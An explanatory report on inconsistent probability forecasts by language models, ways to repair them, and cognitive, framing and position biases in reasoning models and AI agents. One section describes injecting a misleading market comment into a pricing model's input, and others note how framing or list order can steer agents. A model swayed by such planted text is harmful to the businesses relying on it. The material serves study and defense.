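Inconsistent forecasts, like cyclic preferences, can give a trader a sure profit. Researchers have found such inconsistencies in reasoning models as well as ordinary ones. Extra computation seems to help most when it is used to compare related forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and much less when it is used on each forecast separately.

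### How inconsistent probabilities guarantee a profit

Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election and will bet at those odds. It will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the first party wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. A trader sells it both tickets for $1.20. Only one party can win, so the trader pays out at most $1 and keeps at least $0.20. If the model had given each party 40%, and nobody else could win, the trader would instead buy both tickets for $0.80 and collect $1.

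The trader can profit without an opinion about the election. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a trader can guarantee a profit against a set of probabilities exactly when they break the rules of probability. A forecaster can follow the rules and still be badly wrong, for example by giving a 100% chance of winning to the party that loses.

If the model never changed its odds, a trader could repeat the same trade forever and make unlimited profit from even a tiny inconsistency. To get a finite measure, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) treats the forecasts as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automatic dealer that adjusts its prices as people trade. Someone who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p receives log p − log p₀ dollars if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it does not. A negative amount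 is a loss. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by moving the prices.

If a model gives probability a to an event and b to its negation, the metric is

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

When a and b add up to 1, the expression inside the logarithm is 1, so the profit is zero. For the pair (0.5, 0.6), the expression is √0.2 + √0.3 = 0.995, which gives a profit of about $0.01. The trader earns this by lowering the event's price to about 0.45 and the negation's to about 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.6 cents on the first move and gains 11.7 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 on the second.

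For (0.5, 0.7), the expression is √0.15 + √0.35 = 0.979 and the profit is about $0.04, so doubling the excess over 100% roughly quadruples the profit. An error of the same size yields more profit when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. The pair (0.89, 0.01) misses 100% by ten points, as (0.5, 0.6) does, but its profit is about $0.057.

### The forecasters of 2024

Paleka and colleagues used this metric to test 15 forecasting set-ups. They ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, with and without asking them to reason first, and also tested OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, and concerned events after the models' training data ended. A language model combined these questions into logically related sets, and each forecaster answered every question separately.

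The ten checks tested different rules of probability. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, and two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. An event should be no more likely than something it implies. The chance that P and Q both happen should equal the chance of P multiplied by the chance of Q given P. The other checks covered combinations such as "P or Q". A set of forecasts failed if the trader could guarantee a profit of at least $0.01.

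More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The correlation between the Brier score and the average arbitrage profit was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For the check on P and Q, it was 0.92 and 0.71, respectively. But for negation on the news questions it was −0.36, so the forecasters that did better on that check tended to be less accurate.

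Some of the overall correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score on the same two sets of questions, not far below the correlations for arbitrage profit.

The reasoning models were not especially consistent. On the news questions, a trader could make an average profit of 0.06 against o1-mini, twice the 0.03 against GPT-4o-mini. The results for the share of failed checks were more mixed.

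| Check, news questions | o1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Event and negation | 52% | 43% |
| Two wordings of one question | 53% | 27% |
| Event and something it implies | 18% | 10% |
| P, Q given P, and both | 66% | 88% |
| The same with three events | 54% | 85% |

The reasoning model, o1-mini, failed more often than GPT-4o-mini on the simplest checks but less often on those that require multiplying probabilities. It may reason afresh about each question and reach a somewhat different number each time, which would hurt it most on two wordings of the same question. The test can't separate this explanation from other differences between the models or from the difference in prompts, since GPT-4o-mini answered with a bare number while o1-mini was asked for detailed reasoning. There is even less evidence on o1-preview. Paleka and colleagues ran it on only 50 sets per check because of its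 cost, against 500 for the other models, and they plot its results without tabulating them.

### Newer models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models at their providers' default reasoning settings. (A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that guarantees a profit.) They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar of tickets, counting each ticket at the amount it pays if it wins. On this scale, the model that gave both parties 60% would lose 10 cents.

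In one bad case, a model gave a 40% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. If a ticket on each event paid $1 when the event happened, a trader could buy the first two at the model's prices for 78.33 cents and sell the third for 81.67 cents. The trader would keep the 3.34-cent difference whatever happened, because the third ticket pays exactly when one of the first two does.

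A trader could profit from all 15 models, but the amount ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B reasons before it answers and Mistral Small 3.2 doesn't, which fits the idea that reasoning helps. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Andrews and Sarkar did not test the same model with reasoning on and off.

Even GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the questions had more logical connections, such as questions about two stocks at once. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the trader's guaranteed profit tenfold. Giving the model the fraction of past returns in each range made it more consistent, but telling it to calculate those fractions itself and then apply its judgment made it much less consistent. This may be because a more elaborate procedure gives separate sessions more steps at which their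 answers can diverge.

These profits are an estimate of what a trader could make from a business that let a model quote odds. Nobody could have collected them, because the forecasts were not offers to trade.

### Buying consistency with more computation

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the forecasts. Their ArbitrageForecaster puts the trader's calculation to work for the model.

1. It takes a question and generates related ones, such as the question's negation.
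2. It asks the underlying model for a probability for each.
3. It calculates the consistent prices to which a trader would move them, and returns the new price for the original question.

If the model gives a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the corrected forecast for the event is about 0.45. If it gives 0.7 and 0.4 to two wordings of the same question, the corrected forecast is about 0.555.

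One round of correction doesn't guarantee consistency, because each question gets its own set of related questions. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The first corrected forecast combines 0.5 and 0.6, giving about 0.55, while the second combines 0.6 and 0.7, giving about 0.65. Applying the procedure to its own output addresses this, but the number of model calls grows quickly. With all ten checks, one round takes 49 calls per question and four nested rounds take 49⁴, or almost six million. Paleka and colleagues estimated that, with GPT-4o-mini, one round would cost about $0.02 per question and four would cost about $2,500, so they tested only a few checks.

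The results below are for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions, after four rounds. The "expected evidence" check requires the chance of P to equal the average of its chances if Q happens and if Q doesn't, weighted by how likely each case is.

| Checks used for the repair | Profit on those checks, before and after | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
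| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every version improved on the checks it used, but Paleka and colleagues concluded that none reliably improved accuracy or results on other checks. The negation version made the model less accurate and more than doubled the profit available on the check on P and Q, from 0.062 to 0.131. The paraphrase and expected-evidence versions did somewhat better overall, perhaps because they average several forecasts of the same event.

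This makes it hard for a forecaster to use consistency as protection against a trader. The forecaster has to guess which relations the trader will look for and repair each of them, while the trader needs to find only one that it missed. Consistency alone also doesn't show which of two conflicting forecasts to trust, and a model can pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks by answering 50% to every question.

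### Comparing the reasons as well as the numbers

A newer method does much better by using the reasoning behind each forecast. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 searched the web and separately forecast each question in a group of related questions. These covered an event's negation, a full set of alternative outcomes, and broader or narrower versions of the event. A smaller model trained for this task then read all the forecasts and their reasoning and gave each question a new probability. Its training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

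Before this step, GPT-5.1's forecasts for an event and its negation, which should add up to 100%, had a mean squared error of 0.047, equivalent to a total off by about 22 percentage points. The trained model's squared error was 89% lower. Yuan and colleagues compared its overall results with those of simpler methods on questions published after the trained model's release.

| Method | Brier score | Violations among alternative outcomes |
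|---|---|---|
| Trained model, with reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% |

When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning from the trained model's input, the improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as with the purely mathematical correction. So the written reasoning evidently contained information about which forecasts to trust that wasn't in the numbers alone.

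Averaging ten independent runs reduces random scatter by about two-thirds. If scatter were the only cause of the inconsistency, violations should have fallen by at least that much, but they fell by 42%. Much of the inconsistency therefore seems to be systematic, and averaging more runs won't remove that part.

The method still covers only the three kinds of relation it was given, and someone has to identify the related questions first. A trader could look for a connection outside the group.

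### Training models to forecast

Training might make each forecast good enough that the set becomes consistent without repair, but this depends on the reward. *DeepSeek-R1*'s reward for a correct answer, for example, is the same however confident the model was. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) warns that right-or-wrong rewards can therefore worsen calibration even as accuracy improves. A calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time.

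Rewarding a low Brier score gives a model an incentive to forecast an event's true probability. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30. More generally, if the true chance is q, the expected score for forecasting p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that adding the Brier score to a reward for correct answers improves both accuracy and calibration.

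The training algorithm also affects forecast quality. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that standard GRPO-style updates could make forecasting models extremely overconfident or cause training to collapse. A model trained with an adapted method made more accurate and better calibrated forecasts than a leading reasoning model, and its hypothetical trades at prediction-market prices made a profit.

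Accuracy rewards discourage inconsistency only weakly. If a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning and one of them wins, its squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If it had given each party 50%, the total would have been 0.50. The inconsistency that guarantees a loss of 20 cents therefore worsens the score by only 4%. This may be why Andrews and Sarkar found a hundredfold range in guaranteed profits among models whose Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

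*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) provides the most direct before-and-after test of forecasting training. It ran the ten checks on a set of long-range questions before and after training Qwen3-8B to forecast by reinforcement learning. The average arbitrage profit fell by 15%. It fell by 75% on the check that compares "P and Q" with its parts and by 67% on events and their consequences, but results on the negation check got worse. Since Qwen3-8B was already a reasoning model, the test measures the effect of forecasting training, not of reasoning training in general.

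Training can also penalise inconsistency directly. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) added a penalty for the profit a simulated trader could make. On pairs of an event and its negation, the median inconsistency was 0.282 after ordinary training, 0.118 with an added Brier-score term, and 0.0015 with both that term and the trader penalty. Accuracy on facts also improved. However, the paper warns that larger models may look more consistent partly because they give degenerate answers more confidently, which the measure can't distinguish from real improvement. For example, a model that gives 0% to an event and 100% to its negation offers a trader no sure profit, even if the event happens.

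### Prices that change with the presentation

A model can also lose money without quoting inconsistent odds, if someone else can influence the prices it sets. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested this in simulated markets where two or three firms each let a language model set their price for 300 rounds. Every firm had a cost of $1 per unit, and every model received the exact formula for customer demand. The researchers changed how market information was presented to one firm's model by writing a rival's price as "147 cents" instead of "1.47", listing the firms in a different order, or adding a comment such as "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand." None of these changes affected the simulated demand or included instructions on what to charge.

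The comment usually had the largest effect. The figures below show average profit per firm per round in two-firm markets, in cents per potential customer, converted from Lee and Park's profit index. In the last column, a filter deleted the comment before the model read it.

| Model | No comment | "Stagnating" comment | Comment filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 | 1 | 23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 | 0 | 29 |
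| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 18 | 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | −22 | 26 |

Neutral sentences in the same place had much smaller effects, so the comment's content mattered, not just the extra text. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Changes in format and order sometimes raised profits instead, so an attacker would find these changes harder to use.

A rival that planted the comment might not gain from it. In the two-firm markets with open models, the other firm's price moved by 83 to 99% as much as the target's, so both firms charged less and customers benefited most clearly. A large buyer able to plant a gloomy sentence in a supplier's market data would therefore have more reason to do so than a competitor.

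Lee and Park do not report using extended thinking with any of the twelve models. Most of the models, including GPT-4o, are not reasoning models. Claude Haiku 4.5 can use extended thinking, but they prompted it only to give its reasoning and then a price, and they limited its output to 512 tokens.

This leaves untested a case where reasoning should help. Anyone with the demand formula can calculate that each firm will charge about $1.47 if both choose their best response to each other, and a remark about weakening demand doesn't change that calculation. Real markets seldom have such a formula, and a report of weakening demand may be true. A pricing model then has to judge whether to believe the source, and that judgment is much harder to check than arithmetic.

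## Do reasoning models resist anchoring, framing and similar biases?

Reasoning models still change their answers in response to numbers and wording that should make no difference. The most direct comparison, by Kraishan, found no sign that reasoning training or longer thinking reduces these shifts. Other studies have found that reasoning models do better, mainly on questions where a calculation shows that the tempting answer is wrong. Good results on famous puzzles are harder to interpret because those puzzles were probably in the models' training data.

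### The biases and how Kraishan tested them

Kraishan's 30 scenarios come from the public benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Malberg's team wrote a template for each of 30 biases and had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 management decisions. Kraishan chose six of the biases and drew five scenarios at random for each.

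| Bias | What people tend to do | What differs between the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Give estimates too close to a number they have just seen | One version first asks whether the answer is above a given number |
| Framing | Judge the same fact differently when its wording changes | A result appears as a success rate or as a failure rate |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | The order of a sure gain and a gamble that could lose |
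| Escalation of commitment | Stick with a failing decision because it was their own | The failing decision was the model's or someone else's |
| Availability | Overrate the chance of events that come easily to mind | One version mentions a recent example |
| Confirmation | Discount evidence against what they already believe | The model has or has not already decided on the proposal it is reviewing |

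In one of the benchmark's anchoring tests, a marketing manager must decide what share of a budget to spend promoting a new service on social media. The possible answers run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. One version contains only the question about the share, while the other begins with a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

On Kraishan's bias score, a move in the average answer from 4 to 5 on a 7-point scale scores 1/6, or 0.167. The score is negative if people tend to move the other way. Kraishan averaged ten answers to each version at each setting, and ignored the sign when comparing models, so equal shifts in either direction counted as equal bias.

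### Reasoning models compared with their siblings

Across the seven models and 12,350 calls, the reasoning model in each of the four model families was slightly more biased than its non-reasoning counterpart. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 0.299 with thinking and 0.243 without, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.275 against 0.249 for DeepSeek-V3. The average gap was +0.031 (p = .157). If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

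The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.010 to +0.074. Even the most favourable end, a reduction of 0.010, would remove only about 4% of the bias in the non-reasoning models, which scored around 0.25. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely on these scenarios.

More thinking didn't reliably reduce bias either. Claude Haiku 4.5 gives the cleanest test because it thought more when its thinking limit was raised. Its bias changed by +0.003 for each doubling of reasoning tokens, or about +0.03 between no thinking and 620 tokens, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1's bias rose reliably, but only between no thinking and a little thinking. None of the models thought long enough to rule out a benefit from much longer thinking.

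The loss-aversion scenarios make these averages harder to interpret. Their two versions offer the same sure gain and the same gamble in opposite orders. A model that always prefers the gamble scores far from zero, even though order doesn't affect its choice, while a model that always picks the first option scores about zero. The five scenarios make up a sixth of the test but contribute about a third of the total bias score, because they averaged −0.586. If thinking makes a model follow its own preference more consistently, the model will look more biased on these scenarios, which could explain part of the small gap between reasoning models and their siblings.

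### Results for each bias

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

Kraishan used only five scenarios per bias. After correcting for testing six biases at once, Kraishan found just two of these results statistically significant: anchoring in the human direction (p = .037) and framing in the opposite direction (p = .010). All seven models tended in the opposite direction from humans on escalation, confirmation and loss aversion, but the results varied too much between scenarios to show that this would hold for new ones. None of the six biases changed reliably with the amount of thinking.

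A score of 0.163 means the anchor moved the average answer by about 16 percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%, which is a large shift in practice. The effect ranged from 0.11 in the thinking version of Qwen3 to 0.20 in Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking. Some of this shift may be sensible, since a manager who hears "more than 87%?" could infer that 87% is a realistic figure. But whoever writes the question can still shift the answer by choosing the number.

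In the framing result, models gave less favourable ratings when the wording was positive. Suppose a purchasing assistant reads either that a supplier delivers 95% of orders on time or that it delivers 5% late. Most people would prefer the first description. If the assistant rates the supplier higher after reading the second, the supplier can advertise its 5% lateness. Someone who wants to exploit a bias needs a predictable shift, and can find its direction by trying both wordings. A reversed bias may be easier to exploit than the usual one, because an auditor who looks only for the human pattern will miss it.

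Kraishan suggests that developers' efforts to make models rational may have pushed them past neutrality. If so, the loss-aversion score could come from models choosing whichever option has the higher expected value, but that depends on the stakes. Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as having even odds of losing the sure amount or winning more than twice as much. It has the higher expected value only if the prize is more than three times the sure amount. For example, a gamble between winning $250 and losing $100 is worth $75 on average, which is less than a sure $100.

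There is also a more mundane explanation for the negative scores. Malberg and colleagues found human-like framing in 20 older models, with an average score of +0.41, but they defined the score differently:

Malberg and colleagues: k × (control answer − treatment answer) / larger answer

Kraishan: k × (treatment answer − control answer) / length of scale

The control is the version without the manipulation, or the positive wording in the framing test. The benchmark sets k to +1 or −1 to give the expected direction. The two formulas subtract in opposite orders, so if Kraishan used the benchmark's values of k unchanged, human-like framing would come out negative, as would any other bias the benchmark scores with this simple formula. The benchmark also has a version of its formula that measures distance from a reference value. That version would be the natural one for anchoring, which is the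 only bias that came out positive.

Kraishan states that positive scores always indicate a bias in the same direction as in humans, which would require adjusting for this. The published formulas don't show whether that adjustment was made, so the reversal should be checked against the raw answers before anyone relies on it. The comparison between reasoning models and their siblings is safer because it does not depend on the sign of the scores.

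### Restating the anchor

Kraishan also tried to reduce anchoring with a simple instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, by an average of 0.015. On the budget question, that would be about 1.5 percentage points, or roughly a tenth of the anchor's effect. Five of the seven models improved, while DeepSeek-V3 got worse.

The p-value was .057, just above the usual .05 threshold. A simpler test that counts only how many scenarios improved gives .063, the lowest value possible with five scenarios. Kraishan contrasts this result with thinking, which did not reduce anchoring at all. I would not put much weight on the contrast, since neither effect was statistically reliable and the improvement was small. But the instruction is only one line long, so it would be easy to test on a few hundred scenarios.

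*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found that reasoning made models less susceptible to anchoring. It tested anchoring in simulated price negotiations, where a first offer can pull the final price towards it, and used OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ to study the effect of deliberation. This is an important counterexample to findings that reasoning models are just as susceptible, because the other side in a negotiation profits from an anchor.

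One possible reason for the difference is the model's confidence in its own answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes research by Owusu and Feldman, who found that confident models can resist an anchor even if they are wrong, and that models with low confidence remained susceptible even when their answers were accurate. A negotiator may have a cost or target price to rely on, and thinking could make that figure more prominent. The marketing manager in Kraishan's scenario has no such figure, so more thinking may give the model no better reason to reject 87%.

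### Why another study found a benefit for framing

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, collecting more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates for eight biases, then varied the details and length of the prompts. Their resistance score, from 0 to 1, is the share of responses that do not show the human bias.

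Kraishan's test did not include three of the biases. Interpretation bias means reading a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous event, such as people laughing as you enter a room. Overattribution means explaining someone's behaviour by their character and neglecting their circumstances. Representativeness means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. The "prospect theory" scenarios test loss aversion.

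The table compares three models of the same size. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Knipper and colleagues use the name "DeepSeek-R1" for smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on the reasoning of the full DeepSeek-R1, which is the model in Kraishan's study.

| Bias | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.602 | 0.865 | 0.818 |
| Representativeness | 0.401 | 0.515 | 0.587 |
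| Interpretation | 0.706 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Prospect theory | 0.664 | 0.722 | 0.774 |
| Confirmation | 0.922 | 0.963 | 0.987 |
| Anchoring | 0.723 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Overattribution | 0.582 | 0.687 | 0.622 |
| Availability | 0.952 | 0.944 | 0.965 |

Knipper and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models resisted framing better but showed no comparable gain on the other biases. Their own results show a somewhat broader benefit. QwQ-32B did better than Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases, and its gains on representativeness and interpretation were nearly as large as its gain on framing.

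The smaller reasoning models did much better on framing but worse on some other biases. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.826 on framing, compared with 0.365 for the Qwen model of that size, but only 0.435 on overattribution, compared with 0.632. The 8-billion-parameter version also improved greatly on framing but got worse on availability and confirmation. At 70 billion parameters, the reasoning model and Llama 3.3 were nearly level on framing and on average. The gains therefore depend on which models are compared, and the models in each pair differ in more than reasoning.

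These results are compatible with Kraishan's because the two framing tests require different things. In Knipper and colleagues' example, the model must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. A model that converts the first figure to an 89% survival rate will choose correctly. Both descriptions are in the same question, and reasoning training rewards this kind of arithmetic.

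In the benchmark that Kraishan used, a model sees only one description at a time and rates it on a 7-point scale, with no correct rating. A model could reason well about a 5% failure rate in one conversation and a 95% success rate in another, and still give ratings that don't match. Of the two tests, this one is closer to what a business faces when a supplier controls the only description the model sees. An obvious defence would be to convert every figure to the same form before the model reads it, but neither study tested this.

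The studies also score bias differently. Knipper and colleagues count only answers in the human direction as biased. If the reversal in Kraishan's data is real, a model that consistently rates positive descriptions lower would look highly resistant by this measure, even though its answers depend on the wording. The studies also used different models. Finally, Knipper and colleagues inferred each choice from free text by searching for the options and nearby positive or negative words, which could misread a long answer that discusses both options before choosing one.

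### Famous puzzles and familiarity

Many tests of judgment reuse problems that psychologists published decades ago. One of the best known describes Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student, and asks which is more probable:

- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Many people choose the second statement because it fits the description better. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

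As with the inconsistent forecasts in the previous section, a trader can profit from this error whether or not the statements are true. Suppose an agent gives the first statement a 30% chance and the second 40%. The trader buys a ticket from the agent for 30 cents that pays $1 if the first statement is true, and sells the agent a similar ticket on the second for 40 cents. The trader makes at least 10 cents.

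A model may answer the Linda problem correctly because it can apply the rule, or because its training data included the problem and its answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much this could matter, from tests of Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that makes fast decisions for other software. Jev chooses among set options and returns a probability for each, but it generates no text, so it writes no reasoning before it answers. The study therefore provides evidence about familiar tests, not about the effects of thinking.

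Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original conjunction problem. Imperatrice and colleagues then edited the problem but kept its logic. Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. It chose wrongly in all 500 runs of this version, with an average confidence of about 95% on a scale where 0 means an even split between the options.

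The researchers wrote 30 more problems of this kind and gave each one to Jev 500 times. Jev was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 responses. It was always right on eleven problems and always wrong on nine. A user who tested only one of those eleven would conclude that Jev had mastered the rule.

Imperatrice and colleagues warn that this does not prove Jev had memorised the original. The edit may have made the problem harder in some other way, and the eleven perfect scores show that Jev can succeed on new versions. Jev also answered all nine of their "cognitive reflection" questions correctly every time, including three adapted ones. One asks what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place (second, not first). A better test of familiarity would compare many famous problems with new ones matched for difficulty.

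Their framing results also depend on wording. In the original problem, Jev chose between a certain outcome and a risky one with the same expected value, described as either gains or losses. It nearly always chose the certain outcome, but describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability it gave to the risky option by 34 percentage points. In an edited version, the same change lowered that probability by 11 points. So the direction of a framing effect can differ between two versions of a problem even in the same model, which is another reason to be cautious about Kraishan's five framing scenarios.

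Such hidden shifts matter when software acts on the probability. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model assigns that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. A cue that raised the probability from 77% to 83% would let the request skip human review without changing the model's preferred option.

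Anchoring also affected Jev, but only slightly. The model read the total of two dice, then chose a sentence of 3 to 9 months for shoplifting. Its average sentence was 6.25 months after a total of 3 and 6.55 months after a total of 9, a difference of 0.3 months. In the experiment with legal professionals that inspired this test, the difference was about 2.5 months. Unlike the question about 87% of a budget, the dice total contains no information relevant to the answer, so the model had no sensible reason to adjust for it.

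### Hiding the words that mislead

If familiar associations cause the conjunction fallacy, removing them should make it less common. Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024) tested this on older models in *Meaningless is better*. They used a problem earlier researchers wrote to avoid the well-known Linda text. It describes a woman with long hair and a colourful coat reading in a café, and asks whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read.

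GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each chose the second option, which was incorrect, in all 20 runs, and Gemini mostly declined to answer. Chadimová and colleagues then replaced the suggestive words with meaningless codes, a method they call hashing. For example, "artist" became "b321" and "likes to read" became "4l5i". Correct answers rose from 0 of 80 to 14 of 40.

The results behind that average varied widely. In the version with bare codes, Gemini was right in all 10 runs and GPT-4 in one. When the prompt added neutral descriptions such as "a type of occupation", GPT-4 was right in all 10 and Gemini in none. Llama 2 was always wrong. In one explanation, Gemini wrote that adding "4l5i" made the option more specific and therefore more likely. It had no stereotype to rely on, so it got the probability rule itself wrong.

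Chadimová and colleagues also gave two early reasoning models the original wording, both as ordinary text and as a table. The table below shows the models' correct answers.

| Model | Text | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (text) and GPT-4o (table) | 0 of 20 | 4 of 10 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Gemini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 2 Flash Thinking | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Reasoning evidently helped Gemini 2 Flash Thinking, while o3-mini improved with the text but not with the table. This fits the idea that reasoning helps most when a rule gives the answer. But the evidence comes from one puzzle with ten runs per condition, and the reasoning models were newer than some of the models they were compared with.

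A more basic problem with hashing as a remedy is that someone has to know which words mislead the model. Chadimová and colleagues found them by reading its wrong answers. The codes also remove information that a real decision may need. In a separate task, models looked for combinations of animal traits that appeared at least twice in a small table. With words replaced by codes, Llama 3.1 405B found 230 of the 235 combinations, up from 194, but it also listed many more that were not there.

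### Newly written dilemmas

Another way to avoid tests that models may already know is to write new ones for each evaluation. Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, did this for decisions in software engineering. They started with 16 pairs of dilemmas and had language models generate about 2,400 more. Each pair has a neutral version and one worded to nudge the reader towards the wrong choice.

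To check that the nudge did not change the right answer, the researchers had a model translate both versions into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and kept a pair only if both programs reached the same decision in the same number of steps. The model that wrote the pair also had to answer the neutral version correctly. Human experts checked a sample of 120 dilemmas and judged 98.5% of them sound.

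The share of decisions that changed with the wording ranged from 5.9% for anchoring to 35.3% for hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known. For five of the eight biases, the share was higher when a dilemma needed more logical steps. From the simplest to the most complex dilemmas, the share rose by 34 percentage points for confirmation bias and 23 for framing, but fell by about 17 for hindsight bias.

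Sovrano and colleagues infer that longer reasoning alone will not remove these biases. Their experiment does not test this, because they varied the complexity of the problem rather than the amount of reasoning. Only one of the six models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, was built to reason at length. The results do show that misleading wording can have the most effect on the software decisions that most need careful thought.

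The rates also depended heavily on which model wrote the dilemmas. Anchoring changed more than 11% of every tested model's decisions on dilemmas written by the DeepSeek model, but almost none on those written by the two GPT models. A low average can therefore mean that the test used weak cues. A seller who can try many descriptions on the same model in advance can beat that average by keeping whichever wording works.

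## Does thinking reduce the pull of answer order and other cues in judging?

Thinking usually makes a model less sensitive to the order of the answers when one is demonstrably right. It helps less when the answers are close in quality. Within a single model, order seems to matter most on the questions it thinks about longest. False claims about what experts or most people believe can also sway models that grade other models' answers, and fake citations still influence at least one judge model from 2026.

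### How position bias works and who can exploit it

If a company asks a model to choose between two suppliers' bids, and position bias makes the model pick whichever bid comes first, then whoever arranges the bids can decide the winner.

The simplest test for order effects is to swap two options and count how many verdicts change. With longer lists, researchers shuffle the options, or move the right answer through each position and compare the model's accuracy. They also need to know how often the model changes its answer when the order stays the same. If 12% of verdicts change after a swap but 10% change when researchers repeat the question in the same order, the swap accounts for about two percentage points.

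*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tested AI shopping agents in 14,976 choices. The agents picked the first-listed product 56.3% of the time, and about 65% when there was little else to sway them. The platform controls the order of the list, so it could sell the top place to a seller who offers the buyer nothing extra. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that telling agents to care about price made them more sensitive to it but left significant position effects.

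The order in which offers arrive can matter even more. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where businesses send proposals to a customer's agent, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions. Even the least affected model, GPT-4.1, took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A business could win by replying quickly instead of offering a better price. If an agent accepts the first proposal without waiting for the others, thinking longer about that proposal would not help.

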